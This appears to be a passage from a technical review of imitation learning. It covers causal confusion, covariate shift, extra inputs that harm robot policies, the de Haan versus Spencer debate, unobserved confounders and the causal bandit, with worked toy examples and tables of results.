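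In the second row, the policy failed every attempt at the new heights, then succeeded in all of them after the researchers corrected one number by hand. It had evidently tied its movements to absolute heights. Because the holder never moved in the recordings, the arm's own position showed where to go as reliably as the camera did.

Removing the robot's own position from the policy's inputs raised the average success rate from 0 to 85 percent at new heights and from 6 to 64 percent after horizontal shifts. The horizontal average also includes two harder tasks, folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. In familiar scenes, the position input made almost no difference. Both versions succeeded in every attempt at three simpler tasks. The policy with the position input did slightly better at folding the shirt (100 percent versus 96.7) and slightly worse at fetching the bottle (90.0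 percent versus 93.3).

The arm that received its own position worked perfectly in the conditions of the demonstrations, even though its own actions determined that position. It failed only after someone moved the table. The cloned driver that sees the brake light, by contrast, fails even on the roads where the human drove, because it now controls the light.

Leaving out the robot's position works only if the policy's actions are movements relative to the hand and the cameras show everything relevant to the task. When Zhao and colleagues instead had the policy output absolute positions or changes in joint angles, it failed every attempt in changed scenes. With only an overhead camera, the policy succeeded in 22 percent of pen task attempts at new heights and 13 percent after horizontal shifts.

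Even an ordinary picture of the scene can make a policy less able to cope with change. When the wrist cameras already provided a full view, the policy never succeeded on a table 100 centimeters high with the overhead camera and always succeeded without it. An overhead image looks different when the table moves, while a wrist camera moves with the hand and can still produce familiar views.

### When depth hurts and when it helps

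Extra information can also do harm in a familiar scene even if it doesn't record anything the robot has done. *Adapt3R* (Wilcox, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that received color images with policies that also received depth, the distance to each point in the image. The paper also tested its own network, also called Adapt3R, which uses depth differently. The table shows success rates in familiar scenes on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on three tasks that require precise insertion.

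| Task | Color | Color with a depth channel | Adapt3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 90.9% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| Coffee | 74.4% | 19.8% | 70.8% |
| Square | 60.8% | 45.2% | 61.6% |
| Threading | 42.4% | 0.2% | 44.0% |

Wilcox and colleagues think that the wrist camera already provides most of the spatial information these tasks need, so the policy overfits to the depth channel. That is plausible, but the success rates alone can't confirm it. Another possible explanation is that the image network, which had been pretrained on ordinary color photographs, adapted badly to a fourth channel.

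Adapt3R also receives depth but uses it only to work out where objects in the image are relative to the robot's hand. It did about as well as policies given color images in familiar scenes, and its success rate on LIBERO-90 stayed above 80 percent when the researchers moved the scene camera to new angles.

Adapt3R needs the hand's position to express locations relative to the hand, though this is the kind of input that harmed the policies of Zhao and colleagues. When Wilcox and colleagues kept the locations in the robot's fixed coordinates instead, success on LIBERO-90 fell from 91.9 to 83.0 percent in familiar scenes and from 71.8 to 61.2 percent with a different robot arm. An input that lets one policy memorize a path can therefore help another policy that uses it to calculate where objects are relative to the hand.

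### Does a correction module copy its input?

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, discuss a different kind of extra input, the action chosen by another policy. They start with a trained robot policy, called the base policy, and leave it unchanged. When it makes a mistake, a human briefly takes over. A small network, the correction module, learns from these takeovers what to add to the base policy's action. Guo and colleagues argue that the module must not receive the base policy's action as an input, and they offer a theorem in support.

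Let b be the base policy's action, h the human's action, and x the images and other inputs. The module outputs a correction Δ(x,b), and the robot executes b + Δ(x,b). During training, the target for the correction is h − b. The error is then

Δ(x,b) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(x,b)] − h.

The expression in square brackets is the action the robot would execute, so the right-hand side is the error of an ordinary clone of the human. The theorem assumes that Δ can be any function of x and b, so the bracketed expression can also be any function of x and b, since adding or subtracting b gives another such function. Finding the best correction is therefore the same as finding the best clone that receives x and b.

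Guo and colleagues conclude that causal confusion is inevitable. In their account, the module copies the base policy's action from its input with the sign reversed. This cancels the action, so the module has to learn the human's entire action from a few takeovers.

The theorem proves that the two problems are equivalent, but not that the module cancels anything. Suppose the human always moves one centimeter further left than the base policy's action, b. The best correction is always one centimeter to the left, and the best clone outputs b plus that correction. The problems are still equivalent, but the clone still makes full use of b. With squared error, the best clone ignores b only if b does not change the expected human action once x is known.

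Withholding b does restrict the module usefully. The robot's action has to take the form b + Δ(x), so the module can't easily discard what the base policy already does well, although a powerful enough network might still infer b from the images and cancel it. The restriction could matter a lot for a small network with little data. The problem would then come from limited data and limited networks, whereas Guo and colleagues hold that no amount of data removes it.

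The effect was tested in a simulated task in which a robot places a soft thermal pad on a target. Success means the pad overlaps the correct target within the time limit. Coverage is the area where the pad and target overlap, divided by the total area they occupy together.

| Policy | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With correction module that does not receive b | 95.0% | 80.4% |
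| With correction module that receives b | 40.0% | 50.9% |

Giving the module the base policy's action clearly removed most of the benefit. It is less certain that this made the robot worse than having no correction at all, because success fell below that of the base policy but coverage rose. The success rates are consistent with 40 attempts per policy, ten at each of four target positions. If so, the base policy succeeded 23 times and the policy with the extra input 16 times, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors.

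In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and made small back-and-forth movements until time ran out. This shows that the correction was poor, but not that the module canceled the base policy's action, b. A more direct test would change b while keeping the images fixed and measure whether the robot's final action changed. If the module cancels b, the final action should stay the same.

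### Three ways an extra input does harm

These cases involve at least three mechanisms, and the table shows how to tell them apart. The held-out loss entries are what we would expect from each mechanism, because most of the robot-arm studies don't compare losses with and without the input.

| What the input does | When the policy fails | Expected held-out loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the agent's own last action | In familiar conditions, once the policy is in control | Lower | Previous action in Pong, past motion in driving |
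| Lets the policy memorize a path | When the table, objects or camera move | Lower or unchanged | Robot's own position, overhead camera |
| Makes the correct rule harder to estimate | In familiar conditions | Higher | Depth channel, probably the base policy's action |

Harm from an extra input counts as causal misidentification, in the strict sense of the brake-light example, only if it comes from the agent's own last action. Such harm can appear once the clone takes over, even if nothing else has changed.

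A memorized path is somewhat similar. The person who placed the pen was presumably guided by the holder's position, so the absolute height of the hand is arguably a nuisance variable too. The result of Zhao and colleagues would count as "causal confusion" in the broader sense the term has acquired. But their policy fails because the scene has changed, and the remedy is different. Varied demonstrations can break the link between the hand's position and the target's if they cover a wide enough range. When Zhao and colleagues collected demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 centimeters, the policy still succeeded in only 12 percent of attempts at 72 and 90 centimeters.

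An extra input can make the rule harder to estimate, either because the network has more to learn from the same recordings or because it receives the information in a form it can't use well. More data should reduce this kind of harm, but may not reduce the harm from the brake light.

The velocity and joint readings that Mandlekar and colleagues tested could belong to the first or the last group. Swapping velocities between recorded frames, as Lee did with a drone's last command, would show how much the policy's output depends on velocity. Comparing the held-out losses would then help distinguish copying from poor estimation.

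### What the helpful inputs had in common

The clearest gains came from inputs that gave the policy information it needed and could not otherwise observe well. Mandlekar and colleagues found that removing the wrist camera lowered success in all four settings with images, for example from 72.0 to 41.3 percent in Transport with proficient operators. On a real arm that had to move a soda can into a bin, success fell from 73.3 to 43.3 percent. The camera probably helps the robot line up its gripper with the object. Memory may have helped for a similar reason, since a single observation doesn't show what the human operator was in the middle of doing.

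The useful inputs also kept much the same meaning when conditions changed. If an object is slightly left of the gripper, the gripper should move left, regardless of how it got there or how high the table is. A wrist camera shows that relationship directly, and Adapt3R calculates it. The hand's absolute height is a reliable guide to the right action only while the table's height stays the same.

An extra input can also be harmless if the policy has learned the correct rule well enough not to need it. This is possible only when the other inputs contain everything the expert used, and it probably explains the MountainCar result of Spencer and colleagues. In the driving experiments by Canevaro and colleagues, readings of the car's own motion helped a policy that was trained by driving in a simulator, where relying on a misleading reading would have lowered its reward.

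An extra input can supply missing information and still make a policy worse. Past motion gives a driving policy information that a single image can't, yet adding it made cloned policies drive worse in three simulators. The robot arms' memory also contained traces of their earlier actions, but it helped them. None of these studies varied how useful the history was separately from how easily the policy could copy from it, so their results don't show whether history will help or hurt in a new task.

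## Is this a causal failure or a form of covariate shift?

De Haan et al. and Spencer et al. describe the same failure, in which a clone comes to depend on an input that reflects its own last action and does badly once it is in control. De Haan et al. argue that the clone has mistaken an effect of braking for a cause. Spencer et al. attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions feed back into its inputs. The two explanations imply different remedies and different expectations about whether more data will help.

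### Why robustness might require the right causes

When the clone takes over, the light no longer shows what a human driver just did, but a pedestrian in the road is still a reason to brake. De Haan and colleagues formalize this intuition by treating any change in the distribution of the inputs X as an intervention, as if someone had set X from outside. A policy that correctly models p(A|do(X)), the expert's action when someone sets the inputs, would then be robust to every such change.

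They state in Proposition 1 that only a learner with the right causal graph can do this. The proposition assumes that the previous step influences every input in every candidate graph, and that the graphs differ only in which inputs have an arrow to the expert's action. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. This rules out two influences that happen to cancel exactly. Under these assumptions, if the learner's model gives the same p(A|do(X)) as the expert's for every X and A, the two graphs are identical.

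Setting the inputs from outside deletes every arrow into them, so an input Xᵢ can be related to the action A only through a direct arrow from Xᵢ to A. By faithfulness, Xᵢ is independent of A exactly when that arrow is missing. Two models with the same p(A|do(X)) have the same inputs independent of A, so they have the same arrows from inputs to A.

The proposition's condition is stricter than good driving requires, because the model has to be right for every possible setting of the inputs. In the toy model, the clone that reads the roadside sign relies on a nuisance variable, yet it makes fewer errors in closed loop than the clone with only a camera. Someone could mislead it by tampering with the sign, but its own driving can't make the sign misleading. The proposition also doesn't account for how heavily the model relies on each input. A network that gives the brake light a negligible weight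 has the wrong graph but may still drive well.

### The objection that nothing is confounded

Spencer and colleagues first made their objection in a 2020 workshop talk, given by Arun Venkatraman and Sanjiban Choudhury. The abstract concludes that neither the model nor the experiments of de Haan and colleagues "exhibit any causal confounding". In the later paper, Spencer and colleagues explain why. The alleged confounder is the previous state and action, and both are in the recordings. By Pearl's definition, the state s and the expert's action a are unconfounded if

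P(a|do(s)) = P(a|s),

which means that the recordings show the same relationship as an experiment that set the state at random.

The equality holds for the driver because, in de Haan and colleagues' graph, the previous step affects the next action only through the present inputs, and the clone receives all of those. Recording the previous step is not quite enough on its own. In the doctor's visits example, people who buy tissues still visit more often than people who are handed them, even if we write down who is ill. The difference disappears only when we compare people in the same state of health.

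In the toy model with a perfect camera, both sides can be right. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is 0.91. If a mechanic switches the light on, P(brake | do(light on)) is only 0.10, the overall share of steps with a hazard. So the light, taken alone, is confounded with braking. But once we also know whether there is a hazard, the expert's action is certain, however the light came on. This part of the dispute is about wording, because de Haan and colleagues are talking about one input and Spencer and colleagues about all the inputs together.

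Behavioral cloning estimates P(a|s), so if the equality holds, it also estimates P(a|do(s)). Ordinary cloning then recovers the expert's policy and, by Proposition 1, the right causal graph, provided it has unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and full support, meaning that every combination of inputs occurs in the recordings. Spencer and colleagues conclude that a clone that fails had too little data or a misspecified model, one that can't represent the expert's policy. Their own clones' good results on standard benchmarks fit this view.

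They concede one point to de Haan and colleagues, which is that the clone can perform poorly even with infinite data if the expert's action has a cause that the learner can't observe.

### What a better camera changes

With a perfect camera, the best clone in the toy model ignores the light. But the rules "brake if there is a hazard" and "brake if the light is on" differ only in the first frame of each hazard and the first frame after it ends. Those are 1.8 percent of frames, or about 18 in a recording of 1,000. A network that has learned to copy the light is right in the other 982, so it has few errors to learn from. Longer recordings contain more of the frames where the rules differ, and the correct rule always has the lower loss in the end. The diagnosis of Spencer and colleagues fits this case.

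An imperfect camera changes the answer. Let c be the share of steps in which the camera is right. With a 0.01 chance that a hazard has just appeared, the earlier calculation for the 95 percent camera becomes

P(hazard | light off, camera reports hazard) = 0.01c / (0.01c + 0.99(1 − c)).

The clone takes the more probable action, so it brakes only if the probability that the expert brakes exceeds one half. That requires 0.01c > 0.99(1 − c), which simplifies to c > 0.99. If accuracy is below 99 percent, the best predictor of the expert never brakes in the first frame of a hazard.

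| Camera accuracy | Chance of a hazard, light off and camera reports one | Error on recordings, camera only | Error on recordings, camera and light | Hazard steps missed in closed loop, camera only | Hazard steps missed in closed loop, camera and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16% | 5% | 1.4% | 5% | 100% |
| 98% | 33% | 2% | 1.1% | 2% | 100% |
| 98.9% | 48% | 1.1% | 1.01% | 1.1% | 100% |
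| 99.1% | 53% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the light has gone off at least once. Between 98.9 and 99.1 percent accuracy, the error on recordings barely moves, while the clone with the light goes from missing every hazard to missing fewer than one hazard step in a hundred. (A clone that draws its actions at random from the predicted probabilities would improve gradually instead.)

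In general, the camera's error rate has to be lower than the rate at which hazards begin. If a hazard began in one step out of 10,000, the camera would have to be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. This assumes that the camera's errors are independent from step to step, which is unlikely for a real camera, so the exact threshold shouldn't be applied to real cars.

Below the threshold, more recordings don't help, because they only bring the clone's estimate closer to 16 percent, the correct figure for the recordings. A memory of earlier camera readings wouldn't help either, because in the recordings a dark light already means there was no hazard a step ago.

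In practice, though, the "camera" stands for everything between the scene and the decision, including how well the network recognizes a pedestrian. More data or a larger network may push the accuracy past the threshold if the errors come from the network, but training can't supply information that is missing from the image because of fog or a blocked view.

### Neither argument covers the 95 percent camera

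With an imperfect camera, the clone can't observe the hazard itself, which is a common cause of the light and the braking. The equality of Spencer and colleagues therefore fails. In the recordings, the expert brakes 16 percent of the time when the light is off and the camera reports a hazard. If a mechanic had switched the light off, the expert would brake 68 percent of the time with the same camera report.

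Proposition 1 doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the clone's inputs include the variables that cause the expert's actions. The expert responds to the hazard, not to the clone's camera reading, so the reading is strictly speaking a nuisance variable too. If someone set both the light and the reading from outside, the expert would still brake in 10 percent of steps regardless of their values, so a policy that took the more probable action under p(A|do(X)) would never brake.

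Only the camera is safe to use, though, because the light's relation to hazards depends on who is driving and the camera's doesn't. Whether that relation depends on the driver comes closer to what matters for the clone than whether an input caused the expert's action.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) separates two easily confused questions: how the expert's action would change if we set the state, and how the learned policy would behave on data generated differently from the training data. De Haan and colleagues answer the second by answering the first, which works if the clone observes what the expert responds to.

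### Three regimes and the density ratio

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the expert is realizable and whether the expert's recordings cover the situations the learner gets into. They measure coverage with a density ratio, which for each state s is how often s occurs when the learner acts divided by how often it occurs when the expert acts. C is the largest value of this ratio over all states. If the learner can reach a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite.

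| Regime | Is the expert realizable? | Density ratio C | What Spencer and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not important | more data and a broad class of policies |
| Goldilocks | no | finite | correct for the shift with a simulator |
| Hard | no | infinite | ask the expert for labels during training, as in DAgger |

For behavioral cloning, they prove that

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + min(TCuε, T²ε).

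As before, T is the number of steps, ε is the clone's error rate in the expert's situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over. The T²ε term is the older worst-case bound. The other term follows from the fact that no state is more than C times as common under the clone as under the expert, so the clone's error rate in its own situations is at most Cε. Over T steps, the clone therefore makes at most CTε errors on average, and each adds at most u.

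In the toy model with the 95 percent camera, a hazard with the light off occurs in 0.9 percent of recorded steps. Once the clone's light is off for good, the same combination makes up 10 percent of its steps, so C is about 11.1. If we count disagreements with the expert, u is 1, and over 50 steps the new bound is

50 × 11.1 × 1 × 0.014 ≈ 7.8 mistakes.

The clone that reads the light makes about 5 mistakes, and the older bound allowed 35. For the clone that reads the roadside sign, C is 1 and the density-ratio bound is 0.7 mistakes, which is exactly how many it makes. The density ratio therefore distinguishes the light from the sign, which the older bound did not. Its definition doesn't refer to causes, but C is large for the light only because the clone's own actions control the light.

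The bound is valid only if the state includes everything the expert responds to. Using only the light and the camera reading as the state would give a C of 2.6 and a bound of 1.8 mistakes, which is fewer than the clone makes. A developer also cannot find C from the recordings, because it depends on where the clone goes.

The toy model with the imperfect camera belongs to the Goldilocks regime because the recordings contain every combination of hazard and light. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems do too, but they call this speculation and don't measure C for any real system. Coverage also isn't enough when mistakes are permanent, because u can then be as large as T.

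### Does the error have to grow with the length of the task?

Later theory supports Spencer and colleagues in the easy regime. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the logarithmic loss. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set Π of candidate policies. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward of the expert − reward of the clone ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

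where R is the largest total reward possible on one attempt. The length of the task enters only through R, provided the same policy is used at every step. If each step can earn up to one point, the loss grows in proportion to the length, as DAgger's does when errors are easy to correct, and not with its square.

The proof covers whole attempts rather than single steps. The clone and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever is acting. A disagreement lowers the total reward by at most R. The older argument multiplies the average error per step by T to estimate that chance, which can be far too pessimistic. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of a disagreement directly from the number of demonstrations. They also lengthened two simulated tasks, the walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, and found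 that the clones' shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow.

An extra input affects this bound only by enlarging Π. In the toy model with a perfect camera, there are 4 deterministic rules that use the camera and 16 that use the camera and the light. With δ = 0.05, adding the light raises the bound by 27 percent. This makes learning slower, but the bound still shrinks toward zero as demonstrations accumulate.

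This guarantee depends on realizability, and Foster and colleagues leave a thorough study of misspecification to others. They also cite de Haan and colleagues' results as an example of instabilities that probably occur in practice but that current theory is too coarse to explain.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that error can again grow with task length in the misspecified case. Even if some policy in Π stays close to the expert over a whole attempt, cloning can select another policy that gets worse as the task gets longer. Some growth of this kind occurs with any method that minimizes a sum of single-step losses. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but requires too much computation to use in practice.

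The toy model with the 95 percent camera has a similar structure. The policy that ignores the light is better, but cloning doesn't choose it because it predicts the recordings less well. This also shows that misspecification alone doesn't explain the harm. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines misspecification error as the part that no better algorithm or additional computation can remove. For the clone with only a camera, this error is 5 percent, both on the road and on the recordings. The clone that never brakes is wrong in 10 percent of steps, and ignoring the light would cut that to 5 percent.

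Even in the easy regime, behavioral cloning can fail when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error can grow exponentially however easy it is to reach a low training loss, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. Their result involves no nuisance variable, so it supports Spencer and colleagues on one point, that a change in the situations a policy encounters can ruin its performance without any mistake about causes.

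### One failure under several names

Both sides agree that relying on the light does no harm while the human is driving. De Haan and colleagues themselves call causal misidentification an effect of distributional shift, and write that confusing causes with correlates may be harmless when the policy is trained and used on the same distribution.

Recent papers often treat the two descriptions as interchangeable. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) lists feedback-driven covariate shift and the copycat problem among the names for variations of what de Haan and colleagues found. *BPP* (2026), on robot policies with long histories, combines both descriptions in the phrase "causal confusion under rollout distribution shift". Rohatgi and colleagues cite both de Haan and Spencer as evidence that misspecification is the cause. Guo and colleagues do take a side, and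 write that Spencer and colleagues "denied" causal confusion, but they add that the hazard remains whatever people call it. Spencer and colleagues accept that the failure happens but reject the causal explanation for it.

Other papers use only one of the two vocabularies. Santana describes a clone's drift away from the expert as covariate shift and presents DAgger as the remedy. *GABRIL* uses causal models and aims for a policy whose output doesn't change when the distribution of the "confounding variables" changes.

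"Confounder" has at least three meanings in this literature. De Haan and colleagues use it for the previous step, and Tagor and colleagues use it for a common cause that the learner can't observe. *GABRIL* applies it to the irrelevant inputs themselves. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* calls the brake light the confounding variable in one passage, but elsewhere describes a confounder as a hidden variable that affects both of the variables it links.

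"Covariate shift" is also used inconsistently. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a mismatch between the recordings and the expert's own behavior, which exists before any clone has acted. This can happen, for example, because the cameras in some rooms record more often than those in others.

### Where the remedies differ

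With a perfect camera, the brake-light failure is covariate shift in the standard sense, as Seo and colleagues also state, because the correct action for each input stays the same. With the 95 percent camera, it isn't covariate shift in terms of what the clone observes, because the probability that braking is correct changes for the same observation. When the light is dark and the camera reports a hazard, braking is correct 16 percent of the time in the recordings and 68 percent of the time once the clone is driving.

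This affects the remedy Spencer and colleagues propose, which is to keep the input and correct the training data for the shift. Their method, ALICE, uses a simulator to estimate the density ratio and gives more weight to recorded situations that the learner meets more often. If the weights depend only on the light and the camera reading, all frames with a dark light and a reported hazard get the same weight, so the estimate for those frames stays at 16 percent. If the weights can also depend on whether a hazard was really present, frames with a hazard and a dark light count about 11 times as much, and the estimate rises to 68 percent, the same as for the mechanic's intervention on the light. Correcting for covariate shift can therefore give the same result as a causal correction, but only if the recordings contain what the expert saw. If the inputs are complete and the only problem is that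 the network is too limited, weights based on the inputs can help.

De Haan and colleagues would instead use interventions to find out which inputs matter and remove the others. In the toy model, removing the light makes the clone miss 5 percent of hazard steps instead of all of them, and it doesn't require estimating a density ratio. But the policy also loses any useful information the input carried, such as the past actions it may need to move smoothly.

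An experiment by Tagor and colleagues suggests that choosing the right inputs and coping with unfamiliar situations are separate problems. Their simulated robots had to cross mazes in a wind that the learner couldn't observe, and one input was a compass that the wind disturbed. Every method that used all the inputs had close to zero success. Cloning with only the inputs that a causal analysis marked as safe achieved 88.9 percent of the expert's success in a medium maze and 71.2 percent in a large one. For a humanoid robot, which needed more than 1,000 steps to cross a medium maze, it achieved only 30.8 percent. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that carried the robot away from the expert's path. When they combined the safe inputs with methods that also learn from the robot's own attempts, the robots averaged 90 percent of the expert's success. The researchers built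 the hidden wind into the tasks and supplied the correct causal graph, so the result doesn't show how often real systems need both corrections.

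## What happens when the expert sees something the learner cannot?

Drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down, even where they can't see it. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how a policy cloned from such drivers can need its history and also be misled by it. The policy doesn't receive the forecast. Its observations from the last few seconds could reveal the ice, for instance if the wheels slipped. But they also include the car's speed, and in the recordings a fast car meant that the driver expected no ice. The policy can therefore treat its own fast driving as evidence that the road is safe. Deleting the history would remove this misleading evidence, but it would also remove the useful evidence.

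### When a clone can match an expert who sees more

A clone can sometimes do as well as the expert even when it can't see everything that affects the expert's actions. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a clone that uses drone footage of a highway to learn when a car should accelerate behind another. In the first version of their example, the driver accelerates 90 percent of the time, and each acceleration earns a reward of α. The other 10 percent are slips that have nothing to do with the traffic. The clone can't see what causes the slips, so it accelerates at random, 90 percent of the time. It earns 0.9α on average, the same as the driver.

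In the second version, the car ahead brakes half the time. The driver sees its tail light and accelerates only when it isn't braking, which always earns α. The footage doesn't show the tail light. The clone again copies the driver's overall rate, accelerating half the time at random, but now its action fits the traffic only half the time, so it earns 0.5α. More footage wouldn't help. The hidden variable affects the outcome directly as well as through the driver's action, so it matters when the clone accelerates, not only how often.

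Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove a general rule for a single decision. In the simplest case, the learner observes everything that the expert acted on, and cloning matches the expert. Otherwise the answer depends on backdoor paths, which are chains of arrows that connect the action to the outcome and begin with an arrow into the action. In the second highway example, the path is

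acceleration ← tail light → outcome.

If some set of the learner's inputs blocks every backdoor path, a clone that uses only those inputs matches the expert. If no such set exists, the causal graph alone can't guarantee that any policy learned from the recordings will match the expert, although the probabilities in the recordings sometimes still make a match possible.

By this rule, an extra input can make up for a missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to the horns of cars behind and to the side. The clone has no microphone, but with cameras on all sides it can work out from the traffic when a horn would sound, and it earns the driver's full reward of 1. Without the side cameras, every policy earns 0.5.

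An extra input can also stop a clone from matching the expert's outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a model based on drone recordings, where the clone could also see whether a car in the left lane was braking. That car responds to the same tail light as the driver, but also to the weather, which affects the outcome. Without this input, the distribution of the clone's outcomes was almost identical to the driver's, with a distance of 0.0018 between them. With the input, the distance was 0.2937.

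As a made-up example, suppose the tail light is on half the time and the weather is bad half the time, independently. The driver brakes exactly when the tail light is on, and the left car brakes if the tail light is on or the weather is bad. The driver then brakes two thirds of the time when the left car brakes, and never when it doesn't. Seeing the left car therefore lowers the best attainable logarithmic loss from 0.69 to 0.48. But a clone that follows these probabilities brakes in two thirds of bad-weather cases and one third of good-weather cases, while the driver brakes in half of the cases in either weather.

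So a clone can predict better and still get different results from the driver, even when it makes only one decision and has no influence on its own inputs. Those results aren't necessarily worse. The distance that Zhang and colleagues measured counts any departure from the driver's results, even one that might be an improvement, such as braking more often in bad weather.

Keeping only the inputs that the expert used isn't reliable here either. Bareinboim and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of several causal graphs with two decisions. In one graph, a clone that used every available input differed from the expert's performance by 0.13 percent on average, while a clone whose inputs satisfied the backdoor condition differed by 0.04 percent. In another, leaving out an input that the expert had not directly used raised the average gap from 0.05 to 0.20 percent. These averages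 are small and vary a lot between models, so they are better evidence of the error's direction than of its likely size.

### The causal bandit

The tail light changes from moment to moment, so the clone's history is little help with its next decision. But ice on the road or a passenger's destination can stay the same for a whole drive, so the clone has time to work it out. Swamy and colleagues study this second case, and their simplest example is a game that Ortega and colleagues introduced.

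The player faces K levers, called arms. One arm, c, is correct for the whole game, and only the expert knows which. The expert pulls it most of the time and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. After every pull, the player gets positive or negative feedback about whether the arm was correct, but the feedback is sometimes wrong. The clone sees all previous pulls and feedback. Wrong pulls have no lasting consequences, so a player could try the arms until the feedback showed which one was correct.

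Let aᵢ be the arm pulled at step i and oᵢ the feedback. A clone trained on the expert's games learns to infer the correct arm from

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ π_E(aᵢ|c) × P(oᵢ|aᵢ,c),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and ∏ multiplies the terms for all past steps. When the clone itself has chosen the arms, the correct inference is

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ P(oᵢ|aᵢ,c).

Swamy and colleagues call these the off-policy and on-policy posteriors. They differ only by the factor π_E(aᵢ|c), the probability that the expert would have pulled arm aᵢ if c were correct. Like the brake light, this factor is informative only if the expert chose the past actions.

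The version by Ortega and colleagues has five arms. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Feedback is positive with probability 0.75 for the correct arm and 0.25 for any other. Suppose the clone begins by pulling arm 3 at random and gets negative feedback. With the expert's factor, arm 3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and each of the other four has 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The clone's belief in arm 3 is then

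0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 0.33.

Without the factor, the probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08. It started at 0.20, so the failure has made the clone more confident in the arm that failed.

| What has happened on arm 3 | Belief in arm 3, own pulls counted as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| One success | 82% | 43% |
| One failure | 33% | 8% |
| Five failures in a row | 89% | 0.1% |

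Ortega and colleagues show three sample games of 20 pulls for each kind of inference, and arm 1 is the correct choice in every game. The players that treated their own pulls as evidence each settled on a different arm (3, 1 and 2). The players that didn't treat them as evidence explored more, and all three ended up pulling mostly arm 1.

### Sharp transitions between success and repetition

Swamy and colleagues ran 100 trials of the five-armed game, each 2,000 steps long, at each of many combinations of the expert's error rate and the feedback's error rate. They checked whether the player still made more mistakes than the expert at the end. The on-policy player matched the expert at every feedback error rate except exactly 50 percent, where the feedback carried no information. The off-policy player matched the expert at some combinations but not others, and a slight change in either error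 rate could move it from success to failure.

In the failing cases, the off-policy player kept pulling the first arm it had tried. In the example Swamy and colleagues show, it was right in one game out of five, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. That is no better than picking arms at random, which is all a clone without memory could do. So the bandit example shows that history can fail to help a clone, but not that it can make one worse.

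A short calculation locates the transition. Let e be the expert's error rate and q the feedback's, with q below one half. Each pull of an arm multiplies the clone's odds on that arm, relative to any other, by

R = (1 − e)(K − 1) / e,

and each piece of feedback multiplies or divides them by

S = (1 − q) / q.

Suppose the clone has become convinced of a wrong arm. It then pulls that arm with probability 1 − e and the correct arm with probability e/(K − 1). The average change per step in the logarithm of its odds on the wrong arm, relative to the correct one, is

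[1 − e − e/(K − 1)] log R − [1 − e + e/(K − 1)] (1 − 2q) log S.

This is positive when R is larger than S and negative when R is smaller. The clone can therefore get stuck forever if a single action by the expert is stronger evidence than a single piece of feedback. In the version by Ortega and colleagues, R is 6 and S is 3, so the clone can get stuck. With that expert, this becomes possible when more than one piece of feedback in seven is wrong. The threshold is one in 17 for an expert who errs 20 percent of the time and three in 11 for one who errs 60 percent of the time.

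A more reliable expert is thus more dangerous to clone in this game. Swamy and colleagues observed the same pattern, and Vuorio and colleagues state more generally that the error is large when the expert's behavior is predictable and the environment's responses are noisy. The expert in the brake-light model is an extreme case because it never misses a hazard.

In the bandit experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the players followed the formulas directly, so the results don't show what training produces. Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent network on games with the same probabilities that Ortega and colleagues used. They generated new expert games for every update, which rules out overfitting to a small dataset, and averaged the results of ten training runs. On the expert's games, the network's choices closely matched the formula that counts past pulls as evidence. When the network played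 by itself, it still matched that formula and did much worse than the expert.

### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues then tested two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each had to run at a target speed that changed between attempts. The expert knew the target speed. The learner controlling HalfCheetah saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and the one controlling Ant found out the target speed after 200 steps.

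The researchers trained policies with behavioral cloning and with DAgger, using either the current observation alone or the last five observations and four actions. History lowered the reward of the cloned policies on both robots but caused no sharp decline with DAgger. DAgger policies with history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than those without it on both robots, in the situations the policies themselves reached. Revealing the Ant's target reduced errors for every method, especially DAgger.

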